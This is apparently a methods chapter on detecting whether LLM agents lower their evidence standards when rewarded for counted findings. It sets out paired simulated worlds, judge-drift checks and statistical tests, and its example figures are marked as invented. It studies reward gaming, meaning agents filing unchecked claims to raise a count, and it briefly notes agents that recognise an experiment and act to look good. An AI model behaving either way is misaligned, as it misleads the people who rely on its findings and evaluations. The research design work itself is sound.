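By day 25 the agent has a much longer context than on day 5, and models often get worse as the context grows, whatever it contains. Ding and colleagues controlled for this by replacing the real session with meaningless text of the same length, much as Arike and colleagues did in their goal-drift experiments. Real sessions shifted the models' behaviour more than the filler did, but shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had a comparable effect. The shift therefore came from having real work in the context, not from the particular history. To attribute a change to counting, a researcher needs to compare the agents with others that have done the same amount of work under a different reward rule. Matching them by number of days is not enough, because an agent that files 30 findings a day builds up a longer record than one that files ten.

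The work can change too. If the agent handles the simple questions first, it will face harder ones later and may run out of time to check them. Even if every question is equally hard, there may be fewer real findings left, which by itself raised the false-claim rate from 6% to 54% in the earlier example. In both cases, the agent's standard would appear to fall in its daily work but not in a probe with fixed evidence.

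A new version of the model can also be mistaken for drift, especially if the provider doesn't announce it. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) proposes testing an agent before and after a model change, with and without the memory and standing rules its operator controls. The sales company can watch for such changes by also giving every round of probes to a fresh copy of the agent with an empty memory. This copy has no history, so if its results change by more than chance would explain, the model or something else in the setup has changed.

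Finally, many of these measures use a language model as a judge to extract claims or decide whether evidence supports them, and a new version of the judge may be stricter or more lenient. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three judges on a fixed set of machine learning research proposals. The newer Qwen judge was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote a specific explanation for each one.

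Anchor items can show whether the judge has changed. They are outputs with fixed human labels that the current judge rescores at intervals. The agent can't affect them, so any change in their scores must come from the judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a monitor based on this principle. It correctly identified the judge as the source of the change in all 60 runs where the judge's model had changed without notice, and in 110 of 120 runs where the judge had instead received a stricter prompt.

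Li also tried the common practice of running an ordinary significance test after every new anchor score. Each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, but repeated testing raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed. Li's monitor instead uses a test that stays valid however often someone checks the results.

The remedy depends on how the judge has changed. Zhang and Yang suggest checking about 200 anchor scores. If the judge has become uniformly harsher or more lenient, the researcher can adjust its scores. If it now ranks the items differently, it has to rescore all the old work, and if it gives nearly everything the same score, the researcher shouldn't use it. The anchors need to resemble the real outputs. The newer Gemma judge, for example, was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on Zhang and Yang's anchors but by only 0.11 on the wider set of proposals, and the smaller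 shift could have been chance.

An experimenter who has saved every output can avoid much of this by having one version of the judge score them all at the end, in random order and without seeing the dates. Rescoring doesn't help if the judge also rewarded the agents, because any change in the judge during the 20 days changed the scoring rule, and the agents may have responded to that change.

### Whether drift speeds up or levels off

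Two papers give opposite impressions of how drift develops. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) introduced the Agent Stability Index, which combines 12 measures into a number between 0 and 1. Response consistency counts for 30% of the index, tool use and coordination between agents for 25% each, and a group of measures that includes errors and human interventions for 20%. The first 20 interactions are the baseline, and an agent counts as drifting when the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

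Rath reports that the index fell by 0.08 per 50 interactions at first and by 0.19 per 50 between interactions 300 and 400, while task success fell from 87.3% to 50.6%. These figures come from 847 simulated workflows, not deployed agents. The simulation was meant to reproduce the behaviour of GPT-4 and Claude models, so the acceleration depends on the assumptions about those models built into it. The acceleration is therefore a hypothesis to test, and the rates are not a sound basis for predicting how fast a real agent will decline.

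The index would also be a poor measure of evidence standards. Only one of its 12 measures, the match between confidence and accuracy, bears directly on them, and it has a weight of 10%. Several of the others penalize any change. A sales agent that raised its standard by re-testing twice as many findings would use its tools differently, so its stability score could fall.

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) tested real models and found that drift levelled off. In one task, models rewrote a passage under fixed rules for eight turns while receiving requests that conflicted with those rules. In another, they played customers in shopping and airline conversations. Dongre and colleagues measured drift at each turn as the KL divergence between the model's next-word probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, the reference for staying on goal. Each model's divergence fluctuated around a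 level instead of continuing to grow. In the customer conversations, reminding the models of their goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced the average divergence by 6% to 12%.

To estimate the level, they related each change in the divergence D to its current value:

D at the next turn − D now = a + bD

The average change is zero when D = −a/b. For Llama 3.1 70B in the rewriting task, a was 15.5 and b was −1.05, which gives a level of about 14.8. Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative b as a restoring force that pulls the model back towards this level. However, random variation around a constant would also produce a slope near −1, because an unusually high value is normally followed by a lower one. The fit therefore supports a steady level but not a force that maintains it.

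One fit, for Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, doesn't support a steady level because b was −2.44. Under the equation, a deviation of 1 above the level would become 1.44 below it on the next turn and about 2.1 above it on the turn after, so the divergence would swing more and more widely. The estimate is probably so unstable because eight turns provide only seven changes to fit.

The papers don't strictly contradict each other, since a model can hold steady for ten turns and still decline after 300. Ding and colleagues studied 57 real coding sessions, which cover much longer periods, and measured whether models kept the reserved tone of an assistant, for example by declining to name a favourite programming language. The tone had usually shifted by the first measurement, a tenth of the way through a session, and then moved back slightly, which looks more like levelling off. Summarizing the earlier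 context to save space, which happened 169 times, made almost no difference. However, the five judges disagreed about whether the average shift was even in the expected direction.

None of these studies varied a scoring rule or measured how much evidence an agent required, so they can't predict what the sales agent will do, but they can help a researcher decide when to measure it. If the agent's threshold falls from 4.0 to 2.5 during days 6 to 8 and then stays there, probes on days 10 and 25 will show no drift, and a researcher may mistake the whole change for an immediate response. Several probes on day 6 and one on each of the next few days would show the fall as it happened. If the decline speeds up only after several hundred interactions, as in Rath's simulation, 20 days may be too short to see it.

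## Building pairs of simulated worlds that differ only in the evaluator

To show that an evaluator changed an agent's evidence standard, a researcher has to compare the agent with one that worked under a different evaluator but otherwise in the same conditions. A company can't do this with real customers because it can't run the same month twice, but it can do it in a simulation. A world is one complete run of a simulation, with its agents, tasks, history and evaluator. Paired worlds have the same starting conditions, tasks and random draws, but different evaluators.

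Putting agents with different rewards into one world would take fewer resources, but the results would be harder to interpret. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a simulated research lab where agents work on about 1,500 open problems, and the game ends when one of them reaches a target for public engagement, credit or coins. Some agents can try to win by writing many papers, and others by building an audience or trading. Comparing the agents that write many papers with the rest wouldn't isolate the effect of rewarding papers, because the agents choose their own strategies and affect one another through the shared world. With separate worlds, the researcher decides which agents face which evaluator, and careless findings in one world can't reach agents in the other.

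### Matched worlds in Science Utopia

*Science Utopia?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses matched worlds to study how academic rules affect research. The simulated researchers all run on the language model Qwen3-32B. Each year they choose research topics, submit papers, review one another's submissions, apply for grants and decide whether to resubmit rejected work. Research and resubmission use up a researcher's budget, and researchers leave when theirs runs out.

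An experiment by Jin and colleagues comes close to rewarding output counts. They ran four worlds for ten years, each starting with 300 university researchers. Each world allowed either one or two submissions per completed project, and its number of grants either grew with demand or stayed fixed.

| Number of grants | Rise in accepted papers when the limit doubled | Original researchers active in year ten, one submission | Original researchers active in year ten, two submissions |
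|---|---|---|---|
| Grows with demand | 69% | 49% | 29% |
| Fixed | 63% | 39% | 24% |

Accepted output rose by 63% to 69% while participation fell sharply, but the rise in output is partly a result of the rules. Each conference accepts about 30% of the papers it receives, whatever their quality, so more submissions nearly always lead to more accepted papers. They also lead to more rejections, and each resubmission uses up some of the researcher's resources, which probably helps explain why some researchers left.

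The agents choose and submit existing computer science papers from 2016 to 2025, so the experiment can't show them producing weaker evidence. Peer review also works the same way in all four worlds. A test of the effect of counting would need agents that do their own research and some worlds that reward papers without reviewing them.

Jin and colleagues ran only one world for each combination of rules, so they can't tell how much the results would vary by chance. Their comparison of research strategies is stronger on this point because it used ten matched sets of worlds. Worlds with many researchers who explored topics close to their expertise ended with 8.5 more active research topics than worlds where most researchers stuck to familiar topics.

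Another of their comparisons shows that matched starting conditions don't guarantee matched histories. Two worlds began with the same 1,202 researchers, and only one allowed resubmission. Nobody could resubmit until the second year, so the rule couldn't have affected the first, but the worlds already differed that year, with 1,287 reviews in one and 1,320 in the other. This difference hardly matters for the main result, because by year ten the counts were 3,660 and 1,608, and resubmitted papers accounted for more than the whole gap. But a small change in how often agents re-test their findings could easily go undetected amid such variation.

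### Copying a world partway through

The sales company can avoid differences before the treatment by splitting a single world. It saves the complete state of the simulation after the five unscored days and starts two copies on day 6, one with each evaluator. Both agents therefore start with the same notes, files and unfinished work.

From then on, the company keeps everything else the same, including the model version and its settings, the tools, the daily limit on steps, the sales records and the order of the questions. It should also run the two copies at the same time, so that if the provider updates the model on day 15, the update affects both worlds on the same simulated day.

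A live platform rarely allows such a clean comparison. Lei and Lei (2026), in *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena*, studied a public platform called AITRAP, where 22 agents earn credits for adding steps to chains of reasoning. The platform changed its tax on earnings on 19 October 2026. Two days later, a single update changed both the rewards for several kinds of steps and the way exploring agents chose their actions. Between 19 and 25 October, the top four agents' share of the total activity score fell from 97.2% to 49.4%.

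The new rewards, the tax or the new way of choosing actions may have caused this. No copy of the platform continued under the old rules, and Lei and Lei, one of whom created the platform, don't claim to have isolated a cause. They also found that, in the code, a bonus the platform had described as tenfold typically came to 2.85 times the normal reward. In paired worlds, the researcher should compare the logged payments with the announced rule, since an agent might respond to either.

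### Separating the payment from the information

An evaluator that verifies work usually differs from one that counts output in more than what it rewards. It also tends to give smaller rewards, write longer and more critical feedback, and tell the agent which findings were wrong. Any of these differences could affect how often the agent re-tests its work.

The company can match the average rewards before the experiment starts. In the 60-minute example, an agent that checks everything earns 10 points a day from a counting evaluator and 9 from a verifying evaluator that deducts a point for each false claim. Multiplying the second score by 10/9 makes them equal. The company should then keep this scale fixed. If the counted agent stops checking and its score rises to 30, scaling it back to 10 would remove the incentive that the experiment is meant to test. To find out whether the amount of reward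 matters by itself, the company can add a world where an agent receives the counted agent's daily scores regardless of what it files.

Matching the feedback is easier. Both evaluators can use the same sentence, such as "Your score today is 10", with no praise or criticism.

Testing the effect of information about correctness requires a two-by-two design, in which four worlds start from the same saved state and each gets a different combination of two payment rules and two levels of information. The invented figures below show the share of findings that the agent re-tests on day 25.

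| | Agent doesn't learn which findings held up | Agent learns which findings held up |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for every finding | 45% | 60% |
| Paid for verified findings | 70% | 80% |

Comparing only an agent paid by count, without information, to an agent paid for verified work, with information, would show a gap of 35 points. In the full table, changing only the payment makes a difference of 25 points when the agent has no information and 20 when it does. Changing only the information makes a difference of 15 points under counting and 10 under verification. A researcher who ran only the first comparison might attribute all 35 points to payment.

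The world that rewards verified work but gives agents no information about correctness is hard to build, because scores reveal some of that information. An agent that files ten findings and receives eight points can work out that one was false. The researcher therefore has to withhold scores in both worlds without information until the experiment ends. Agents in those worlds know the reward rule but never see a score while they work, so their behaviour can't show the effect of repeated scores.

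The two worlds with information test drift better. Both agents see a score every day and learn which of their findings held up, and only the payment rule differs. The company would need a fifth world to study an ordinary counting evaluator, which reports its score daily but not whether the findings were correct.

### Recording the truth in every world

An evaluator that only counts claims doesn't check whether they are true, so the researcher has to check them separately. Otherwise, the researcher would know the false-claim rate only in the verifying worlds and couldn't compare it with the rate in the counting worlds.

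A researcher who simulates sales records can decide in advance which relationships are real. Late deliveries might reduce repeat orders, for example, while the colour of the packaging has no effect. A program can then label every finding in every world as true or false and store the labels where the agent can't read them. It can also list the true relationships that the agent examined but didn't file, which shows whether a careful agent is withholding too much.

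The labels that record the true answers must not leak to the agents. In an early test for *The Verifier Is Part of the Simulator*, a program searched every level of the files prepared for the models to confirm that none contained the true answer. The answer entered the record only after the model's choice was final. In the sales worlds, the hidden check should also run outside the agent's time limit, so it doesn't slow one agent more than the other.

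### How pairing reduces noise

Two agents can re-test different shares of their findings just because one had harder questions. If both face the same questions, the difficulty affects them similarly, and its effect partly cancels when the researcher subtracts one result from the other.

Let Y₁ be the share of findings that the agent re-tests in the counting world and Y₀ the share in the verifying world. Suppose that both vary from run to run with variance σ², and that the correlation between paired results is ρ. Then

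Var(Y₁ − Y₀) = Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2Cov(Y₁, Y₀)

= σ² + σ² − 2ρσ²

= 2σ²(1 − ρ).

Unrelated worlds have a correlation of zero, so the variance of their difference is 2σ². With a correlation of 0.6, the variance is 0.8σ², which is 60% less. If the re-testing rate has a standard deviation of 10 points, estimating the average difference with a standard error of 2 points requires 50 unrelated worlds under each evaluator, but only 20 pairs with that correlation.

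Sharma (2025) measured the benefit of pairing in *Paired Seed Evaluation*, using a simulated economy of 100 households in which a government learned a tax policy either with or without a basic income. The two runs in each of 22 pairs shared a seed, the number from which a program generates its random draws. The correlations between paired results ranged from 0.68 to 0.99 for the two outcomes reported.

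In one version, the basic income lowered wealth inequality by 0.039 on the Gini scale, which runs from 0 to 1. When Sharma used the pairing, the 95% confidence interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027. When Sharma treated the same 44 runs as unrelated, the interval was −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

These correlations are probably too optimistic for LLM agents. The simulated government learned its policy inside the simulator, and the seed controlled both its learning and the economy. With LLM agents, much of the randomness usually comes from the language model.

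Sharma also states that researchers can safely treat the runs as independent if the correlation is zero or negative, but this holds only for zero. With a correlation of −0.3, the variance of the difference is 2.6σ². An analysis that ignored the pairing would assume 2σ² and make the result look more certain than it is.

### Tying random draws to events

Common random numbers are the same random draws used for the same events in both worlds. Researchers often try to get them by starting both worlds with the same seed. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) explains why this often fails.

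A typical random number generator turns a seed into a fixed sequence, and each event takes the next number. Suppose the verifying evaluator uses one draw to choose records for a re-run, while the counting evaluator uses none. When the simulation next draws a number to decide whether customer 12 orders again, that number differs between the two worlds. The customer may then return in only one world, even though the evaluator has no influence on customers. The later draws no longer match either.

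Buffalo and colleagues give the example of a vaccine that doesn't work. A simulated epidemic should be the same with and without it. But if the program draws a random number to decide whether the vaccine protects each recipient, every later event gets a different number, and different people fall ill. The averages over many runs remain correct, but the two runs in each pair now also differ by chance. The correlation between them may disappear or become negative, and if it is negative, using the same seed makes the estimate less precise.

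Their solution is to calculate each draw from the seed and the name of the event:

U = g(seed, event name)

The function g returns the same number for the same seed and name, regardless of what happened before. The draw for "customer 12, day 9, repeat order" is therefore the same in both worlds, however many draws the evaluators make. Some events will happen in only one world, but they no longer change the draws for other events.

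The researcher still has to decide what counts as the same event in both worlds, and the right choice depends on the research question. Buffalo and colleagues imagine a patient who sees one health worker in the first world and another in the second. The researcher could tie the random draw for infection to the appointment, which would keep it the same in both worlds, or to the pair of people, which would change it.

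For the sales agent, the random choice of records for a re-run should depend on the relationship that the agent tests. Basing the choice on a label like "third finding of the day" would work poorly, because the third finding might concern deliveries in one world and discounts in the other. "Finding 57" would be no better, since the agent rewarded by count is likely to reach that number sooner. In general, the label that determines the random choice shouldn't contain anything that the evaluator can change.

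The vaccine example also suggests a test. The researcher runs two worlds with the same evaluator and a scripted agent that always acts the same way, and adds an unused random draw to one of them. If the customers behave differently, the simulation still depends on the order of the draws. Identical results are reassuring but don't prove that every event has a suitable name.

### Why the correlation falls

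Paired worlds become less alike over time, even with perfectly matched draws. On day 6 the two sales agents have the same notes. By day 25 one may have filed 600 findings and the other 200, and they may be investigating different relationships. A lucky draw in the delivery data no longer affects both agents if only one of them is looking at deliveries.

The invented figures below show how this changes the number of pairs needed for a standard error of 2 points, if the standard deviation stays at 10 points.

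| Day | Correlation | Reduction in variance | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.8 | 80% | 10 |
| 15 | 0.5 | 50% | 25 |
| 25 | 0.2 | 20% | 40 |

The researcher should therefore plan for the correlation expected at the end of the experiment. Setting the same questions in both worlds every day and measuring with neutral probes both help keep it high.

The language model chooses words partly at random, which adds noise that the simulation's seed doesn't control. Some providers let users set a separate seed for the model, but a hosted model can still give different answers to the same prompt. The provider's computers process many customers' requests together, and the number of requests in a group can change the order in which the computers add numbers, causing tiny rounding differences. When two words are almost equally likely, such a difference can change which one the model picks, and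 the rest of the answer may then differ too.

Running the model on the company's own computers can make it repeatable, but the agents would still soon write different text in the two worlds because their instructions differ from day 6 onwards.

If the effects of the shared environment and the model's randomness add together, ρ equals the environment's share of the variance. For example, if customers and questions account for 30% of the variation in re-testing, matching them perfectly gives a correlation of 0.3.

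The company can measure how much the model's behaviour varies on its own by running some pairs with the same evaluator in both worlds. If the re-testing rates in those pairs typically differ by 9 points, a 9-point gap in one pair with different evaluators is very weak evidence that the evaluator affected re-testing.

### Differences in wording

Pairing removes some of the noise, but it can't correct a badly worded instruction. If the counting rule is a short sentence and the verifying rule is a bulleted list, every pair contains the same flaw, and running more pairs only measures its effect more precisely.

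This effect can be very large. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The instructions described the agents as strategic players trying to maximize their payoff. The researchers wrote this description as ordinary prose, a bulleted list or a table, without changing its meaning.

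With GPT-5.2, agents' cooperation rate was 76 percentage points lower when they read the list than the prose. The largest gap between formats was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2, so testing only DeepSeek would have missed the effect of format.

It is also hard to guess which details matter. Changing how the agents saw the game's history had only small effects. In a simulated social network, showing agents ten posts instead of five made them interact more with people who shared their views, but changing how much they remembered made no significant difference.

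Ye and colleagues recommend testing the changes that could most plausibly explain a result, and testing more when the claim is stronger. The sales company could write each payment rule in three ways, keep the format the same within each pair, and use several models. If paying by count reduces re-testing with all three wordings, the payment rule is a more likely cause than the phrasing. If this happens with only one wording, that wording is probably affecting the result.

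### Agents that guess the purpose

An agent may also behave differently because it recognizes the experiment. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, examined 42 papers that used LLM agents to simulate groups of people. PIMMUR stands for six requirements: varied agent profiles, real interaction, memory, minimal control by the researcher, unawareness of the experiment's purpose, and realism. Of the 34 papers they could evaluate, only three met all six.

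In a test of whether language models are unaware of an experiment's purpose, five models were shown the instructions from each paper and asked what the experiment was about. They answered correctly in 47.6% of cases. The agents in those experiments may still not have worked out the purpose, because the question prompted the five models to look for one.

In another test, recognition did seem to affect behaviour. Zhou and colleagues repeated an experiment testing the theory that friendships tend towards balance, so that the enemy of an enemy becomes a friend. When the instructions listed everyone's relationships, 60.7% of the outcomes were balanced, and the agents often cited the theory by name in their reasoning. The share fell to 34.4% when agents with different personalities had to infer the relationships from conversation. When the researchers tested these and the other changes separately,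 concealing the experiment's purpose had the largest effect.

A model that has read about Goodhart's law might recognize an experiment on counted findings and act out the expected decline, or check more carefully to look good. The company can't hide the payment rule, because the rule is the treatment, but it doesn't have to reveal what it expects to happen. It should also avoid sentences such as "focus on quantity", which would tell the agent how to behave.

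The company can show each world's instructions to fresh copies of the model and ask them to guess the purpose. If they guess correctly much more often for the counting world, the worlds also differ in how easily agents can tell they are in an experiment. Searching the agents' written reasoning for mentions of an experiment would give more direct evidence, though an agent may not write down everything that affects its answer.

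### What simulated worlds can stand for

In *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, Li and Tao (2026) argue that researchers too readily treat groups of LLM agents as models of human society. An agent can talk convincingly like a scientist or a voter without making decisions as one would. Its training rewards plausible text, which doesn't require the stable preferences or limited attention that shape human choices. Real outcomes also depend heavily on how institutions work, including who sees which information and how often anyone checks that rules are followed. If a simulation leaves out these details or represents them crudely, its designers may mistake the effects of their own assumptions for social behaviour.

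In Science Utopia's submission experiment, university researchers start with 100 units of budget, spend 10 on each year of a project and receive 20 for a grant. The number who leave the profession depends on these figures, so the fall in participation from 49% to 29% can't be a forecast for real universities. But it suggests that a policy that raises output might push people out of the profession, which researchers could look for in real data.

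The objection about human behaviour is weaker when the question is about LLM agents, because the company could deploy the same model with the same tools as the simulated sales agent. The objection about the environment still applies, because real sales records are messier than simulated ones and real managers may complain about false findings. If re-testing falls in the counting worlds, the company should expect a similar risk when it deploys that agent under a similar rule. It still won't know how its human analysts would respond to a bonus for every report.

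## Analysing the paired worlds

The researcher measures drift in a pair of worlds by comparing how much behaviour changed under each evaluator. The invented figures below show the share of findings that the agents re-test in one pair.

| Evaluator | Day 6, before the first score | Day 25 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 62% | 45% | −17 points |
| Verifying | 80% | 75% | −5 points |

Re-testing fell by 12 points more under the counting evaluator. In general, the drift D in a pair is

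D = (late share − early share, counting world) − (late share − early share, verifying world).

Subtracting the verifying world's change removes the effect of anything that influences both worlds equally, such as questions getting harder. The estimate still includes the effect of the longer record that an agent builds by filing more findings, and it should, because that record is one way counting can affect an agent.

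The early measurement has to come after the agents have read their rule and before they receive a score. The immediate response, 18 points here, then appears in both of the counting world's measurements and cancels out. If the researcher measured on day 5, when the two worlds were still identical, D would be −30 points, which combines the immediate response with the drift.

The researcher runs only a few pairs to estimate the average of D over all the pairs that the simulator could generate. Sharma likewise defines the effect of a policy as an average over random seeds.

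### Eight invented pairs

Suppose the researcher runs eight pairs and gets these invented values of D, in percentage points:

−12, −9, −15, +2, −7, −11, −4, −8

The eight differences add up to −64, so their mean is −8. Their squared distances from the mean add up to 192, so the standard deviation is √(192/7), or 5.24. The standard error is 5.24/√8, or 1.85. With eight pairs, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.36 standard errors on either side of the mean, from about −12.4 to −3.6.

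This interval assumes that the differences roughly follow a normal distribution, which is hard to confirm from eight numbers. A sign-flip test doesn't need that assumption. It works as follows:

1. Assume that the evaluator makes no difference. The two worlds in a pair are then interchangeable, and a difference of −12 could just as easily have been +12.
2. List every possible combination of plus and minus signs for the eight differences. There are 2⁸, or 256, and all are equally likely.
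3. Add up the differences in each combination.
4. Count the combinations whose sum is at least as far from zero as the real sum of −64. If all eight differences are negative, the sum is −68. If only the 2 is positive, it is −64. Any other change of sign brings the sum to −60 or closer to zero. The mirror images of the two extreme combinations give +68 and +64, so the count is four.
5. Divide by the number of combinations. The two-sided p-value is 4/256, or 0.016.

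If counting made no difference, chance would produce a result this extreme in about 1.6% of experiments. To justify treating the two worlds as interchangeable, the researcher should toss a coin to decide which copy gets which evaluator.

The test needs at least six pairs to reach a two-sided p-value below 0.05. The p-value is smallest when the differences are all positive or all negative. These are two of the 2ⁿ possible sign patterns for n pairs, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/2ⁿ, which is 0.0625 with five pairs and 0.031 with six. With five pairs, even a drift of 50 points in every pair would not bring the p-value below 0.05.

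### How many pairs to run

Six pairs make a significant result possible, but detecting a small drift takes more. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for planning comparisons of language models. Applied to paired worlds, it is approximately

number of pairs = 7.85 × (variance of D) / (smallest drift worth detecting)²

for an 80% chance of detecting that drift at the 5% level. The formula is slightly too optimistic when there are few pairs. After a correction for this, eight pairs as variable as those in the example can detect a drift of about 6 points. A drift of 4 points would require about 16 pairs, and a drift of 2 points about 56.

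Giving the agents more probes reduces only part of the variance. Miller separates the variation between questions from the randomness in a model's answers to the same question, and repeated answers reduce only the randomness. For the sales worlds, suppose the variance of 27 is made up of 15 from having few probes and 12 from real differences between pairs. Four times as many probes would lower the variance to about 16, but no number of probes could bring it below 12.

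Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, unless the aim is to study the model at the new setting. In one example, a model's chance of answering "true" is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Removing the randomness rounds each chance to 0 or 1, which makes the variance three times the minimum that could be reached by repeating each question at the original setting.

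### Why the pair is the unit of analysis

Suppose each world contains ten agents that work for 20 days. Sixteen worlds then produce 3,200 daily records, but these records aren't independent. If one agent files an untested finding and the other nine read it, they may start doing the same. Each agent also carries its own notes from one day to the next. The researcher assigned evaluators to whole worlds, and there were only eight pairs of worlds.

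The usual way to express this loss of information is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of records per world, and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of total variation that lies between worlds. Dividing the number of records by the design effect gives the number of independent records that would carry the same information. The results for 200 records per world are as follows.

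| ICC | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,200 |
| 0.01 | 3.0 | 1,070 |
| 0.05 | 11.0 | 292 |
| 0.1 | 20.9 | 153 |
| 0.5 | 100.5 | 32 |
| 1 | 200 | 16 |

Even a small correlation matters when each world has many records. With an ICC of 0.1, an analysis that treats the records as independent would produce standard errors 4.6 times too small. The formula is approximate because it assumes that any two records from a world are equally correlated, whereas records from an agent's consecutive days are probably more alike than other records. The researcher can avoid this problem by averaging the records within each world and calculating one value of D per pair.

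Ordinary tests of language models have the same problem when several questions share a text. Using results from Anthropic models, Miller compared standard errors that ignored such groups with ones that allowed for them. Allowing for the groups raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 percentage points on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but only from 0.46 to 0.51 on RACE-H, another reading test. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) specifies in advance that all answers to a prompt and its paraphrases form one group, because using the wrong unit is hard to notice when it leaves the estimate unchanged and only narrows the interval.

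In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) studied groups of eight agents that ran on the same model. The agents differed only in a private brief about how to spend a budget. In some runs they discussed the budget in pairs for 30 rounds, and in others they had no contact. Each agent answered a ten-item personality questionnaire at the start and end. Agents that had talked changed their answers by about 0.9 points more than those that had not, summed over five traits, even though the questionnaire did not concern budgets.

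Much of this change may not have come from social interaction. Agents that wrote about the budget by themselves for the same number of steps changed about three quarters as much, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. The ICCs also provide only weak evidence that conversation made agents in the same run more alike. They ranged from −0.079 to 0.129, and the highest came from runs in which the agents never talked. In that condition, 40 agents provided about as much information as 21 independent ones.

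Whole worlds are the unit of analysis because the agents in each one share a history and an evaluator. An ICC estimated from a handful of runs is very uncertain, so a low estimate wouldn't justify treating the sales agents as independent. The choice of unit can change a conclusion. In one of Zheng and colleagues' comparisons, the p-value was 0.014 when they analysed agents and 0.125 when they analysed runs, although the estimated difference was the same. Part of the gap between the p-values may arise because the two analyses used different statistical tests.

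A simulation with thousands of agents is therefore still a single observation of how that world develops. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) criticizes earlier work for relying on single runs. It repeats a simulation of a technology forum 30 times with different seeds and calculates confidence intervals across the runs.

### A model of evaluator and time

The early-to-late difference uses only two points in time. A mixed model uses every day's measurements and estimates the immediate response and the drift together:

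Y = β₀ + β₁C + β₂t + β₃(C × t) + pair and world effects + noise

Y is the share of findings that the agents in a world re-test on a given day. C is 1 in counting worlds and 0 in verifying worlds, and t is the number of days since day 6.

| Coefficient | Meaning | Invented estimate |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | Re-testing on day 6 in the verifying worlds | 80 |
| β₁ | Immediate response: the difference between counting and verifying on day 6 | −20 |
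| β₂ | Change per day in the verifying worlds | −0.2 |
| β₃ | Drift: the extra change per day in the counting worlds | −0.42 |

With these estimates, re-testing falls from 80% to about 76% in the verifying worlds and from 60% to about 48% in the counting worlds. The drift, which is the extra fall in the counting worlds, is 19 × −0.42, or about −8 points over 19 days, the same as in the eight pairs.

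The model is "mixed" because it combines these four coefficients with random effects, which give each pair and each world its own starting level and trend. Leaving out the separate trends is a common mistake that makes the interval around β₃ too narrow, because each additional day then counts as independent evidence about the average trend.

Fitting a straight line can make fast drift look like an immediate response, as widely spaced probes can. If a gap of 15 points opens between day 6 and day 8 and then stays constant, a line fitted to the daily gaps would give a β₁ of about −11, even though the whole gap is drift. The researcher can check for this by plotting the gap for each day or estimating a separate gap for each block of days.

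The measured drift also depends on the scale. Since a re-test either happens or doesn't, many researchers would use a logistic model, which works with log-odds instead of percentages. If re-testing falls from 80% to 70% under verifying and from 50% to 37% under counting, the drift is −3 points in percentages but almost zero in log-odds. Either scale is valid, but the researcher should choose one before seeing the results.

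With only eight pairs, the p-values that standard software reports for a mixed model can be too small. A simple safeguard is to fit a separate line to each world, subtract the two slopes in each pair and apply the sign-flip test to the eight differences.

### Adding the comparison for carry-over

All worlds have the same verifying evaluator from day 26, so the researcher can measure carry-over as the re-testing rate in the formerly counting world minus the rate in the formerly verifying world. The researcher doesn't need to subtract an earlier measurement, because the two worlds were identical on day 5. The researcher can also refit the mixed model to days 26 to 30 alone, with t starting at zero on day 26. The coefficient on C then gives the initial carry-over, and the coefficient on C × t measures how quickly it fades.

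Suppose the average difference on day 26 is −6 points for agents that keep their memory and −1 point for copies that start without it. To find out whether memory matters, the researcher has to subtract the second difference from the first in each pair and test whether the average result, −5 points here, differs from zero. Memory could make no difference even if the −6 is statistically significant and the −1 isn't.

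### Worlds that crash

A long simulation can fail because a server goes down, a model returns text that the program can't read, or an agent fills the disk with reports. If such failures are more common under one evaluator, the worlds that finish no longer give a fair comparison.

Suppose the counting worlds crash in the two pairs that would have shown drifts of −15 and −12 points. The mean drift of the other six pairs is about −6.2 points instead of −8, and the sign-flip p-value rises from 0.016 to 4/64, or 0.0625. Even without the missing results, the researcher can calculate that the two lost pairs would need an average drift of +18.5 points to bring the overall mean to zero, which seems unlikely given the other six.

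*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) shows what to do when too much data is missing. The experiment tested whether an AI agent infers a physical law from data or repeats one it already knows. In each pair of worlds, one followed a familiar law and the other an altered one, such as gravity that weakens slightly faster with distance. Chauhan planned 30 pairs and specified the analysis in advance, including McNemar's exact test, a sign-flip test for yes-or-no results that uses only the pairs where the two results differ.

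By submission, Chauhan had graded results from only two familiar worlds and 20 altered ones. The agent had found the right law in both familiar worlds (100%) and in five of the altered ones (25%). But at most two pairs were complete, and two pairs can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.5. Chauhan therefore reported the counts but withheld the planned comparison.

Chauhan also allowed a run to be repeated only if a technical failure had left it without a completed answer, never because the answer was wrong. Answers that the grading program couldn't read were reported separately. The sales company could adopt similar rules and restart both worlds of a pair after a server failure. But if the agent caused the crash by filing too many reports, the crash is an effect of the evaluator, and the company should report how many such crashes occurred under each evaluator.

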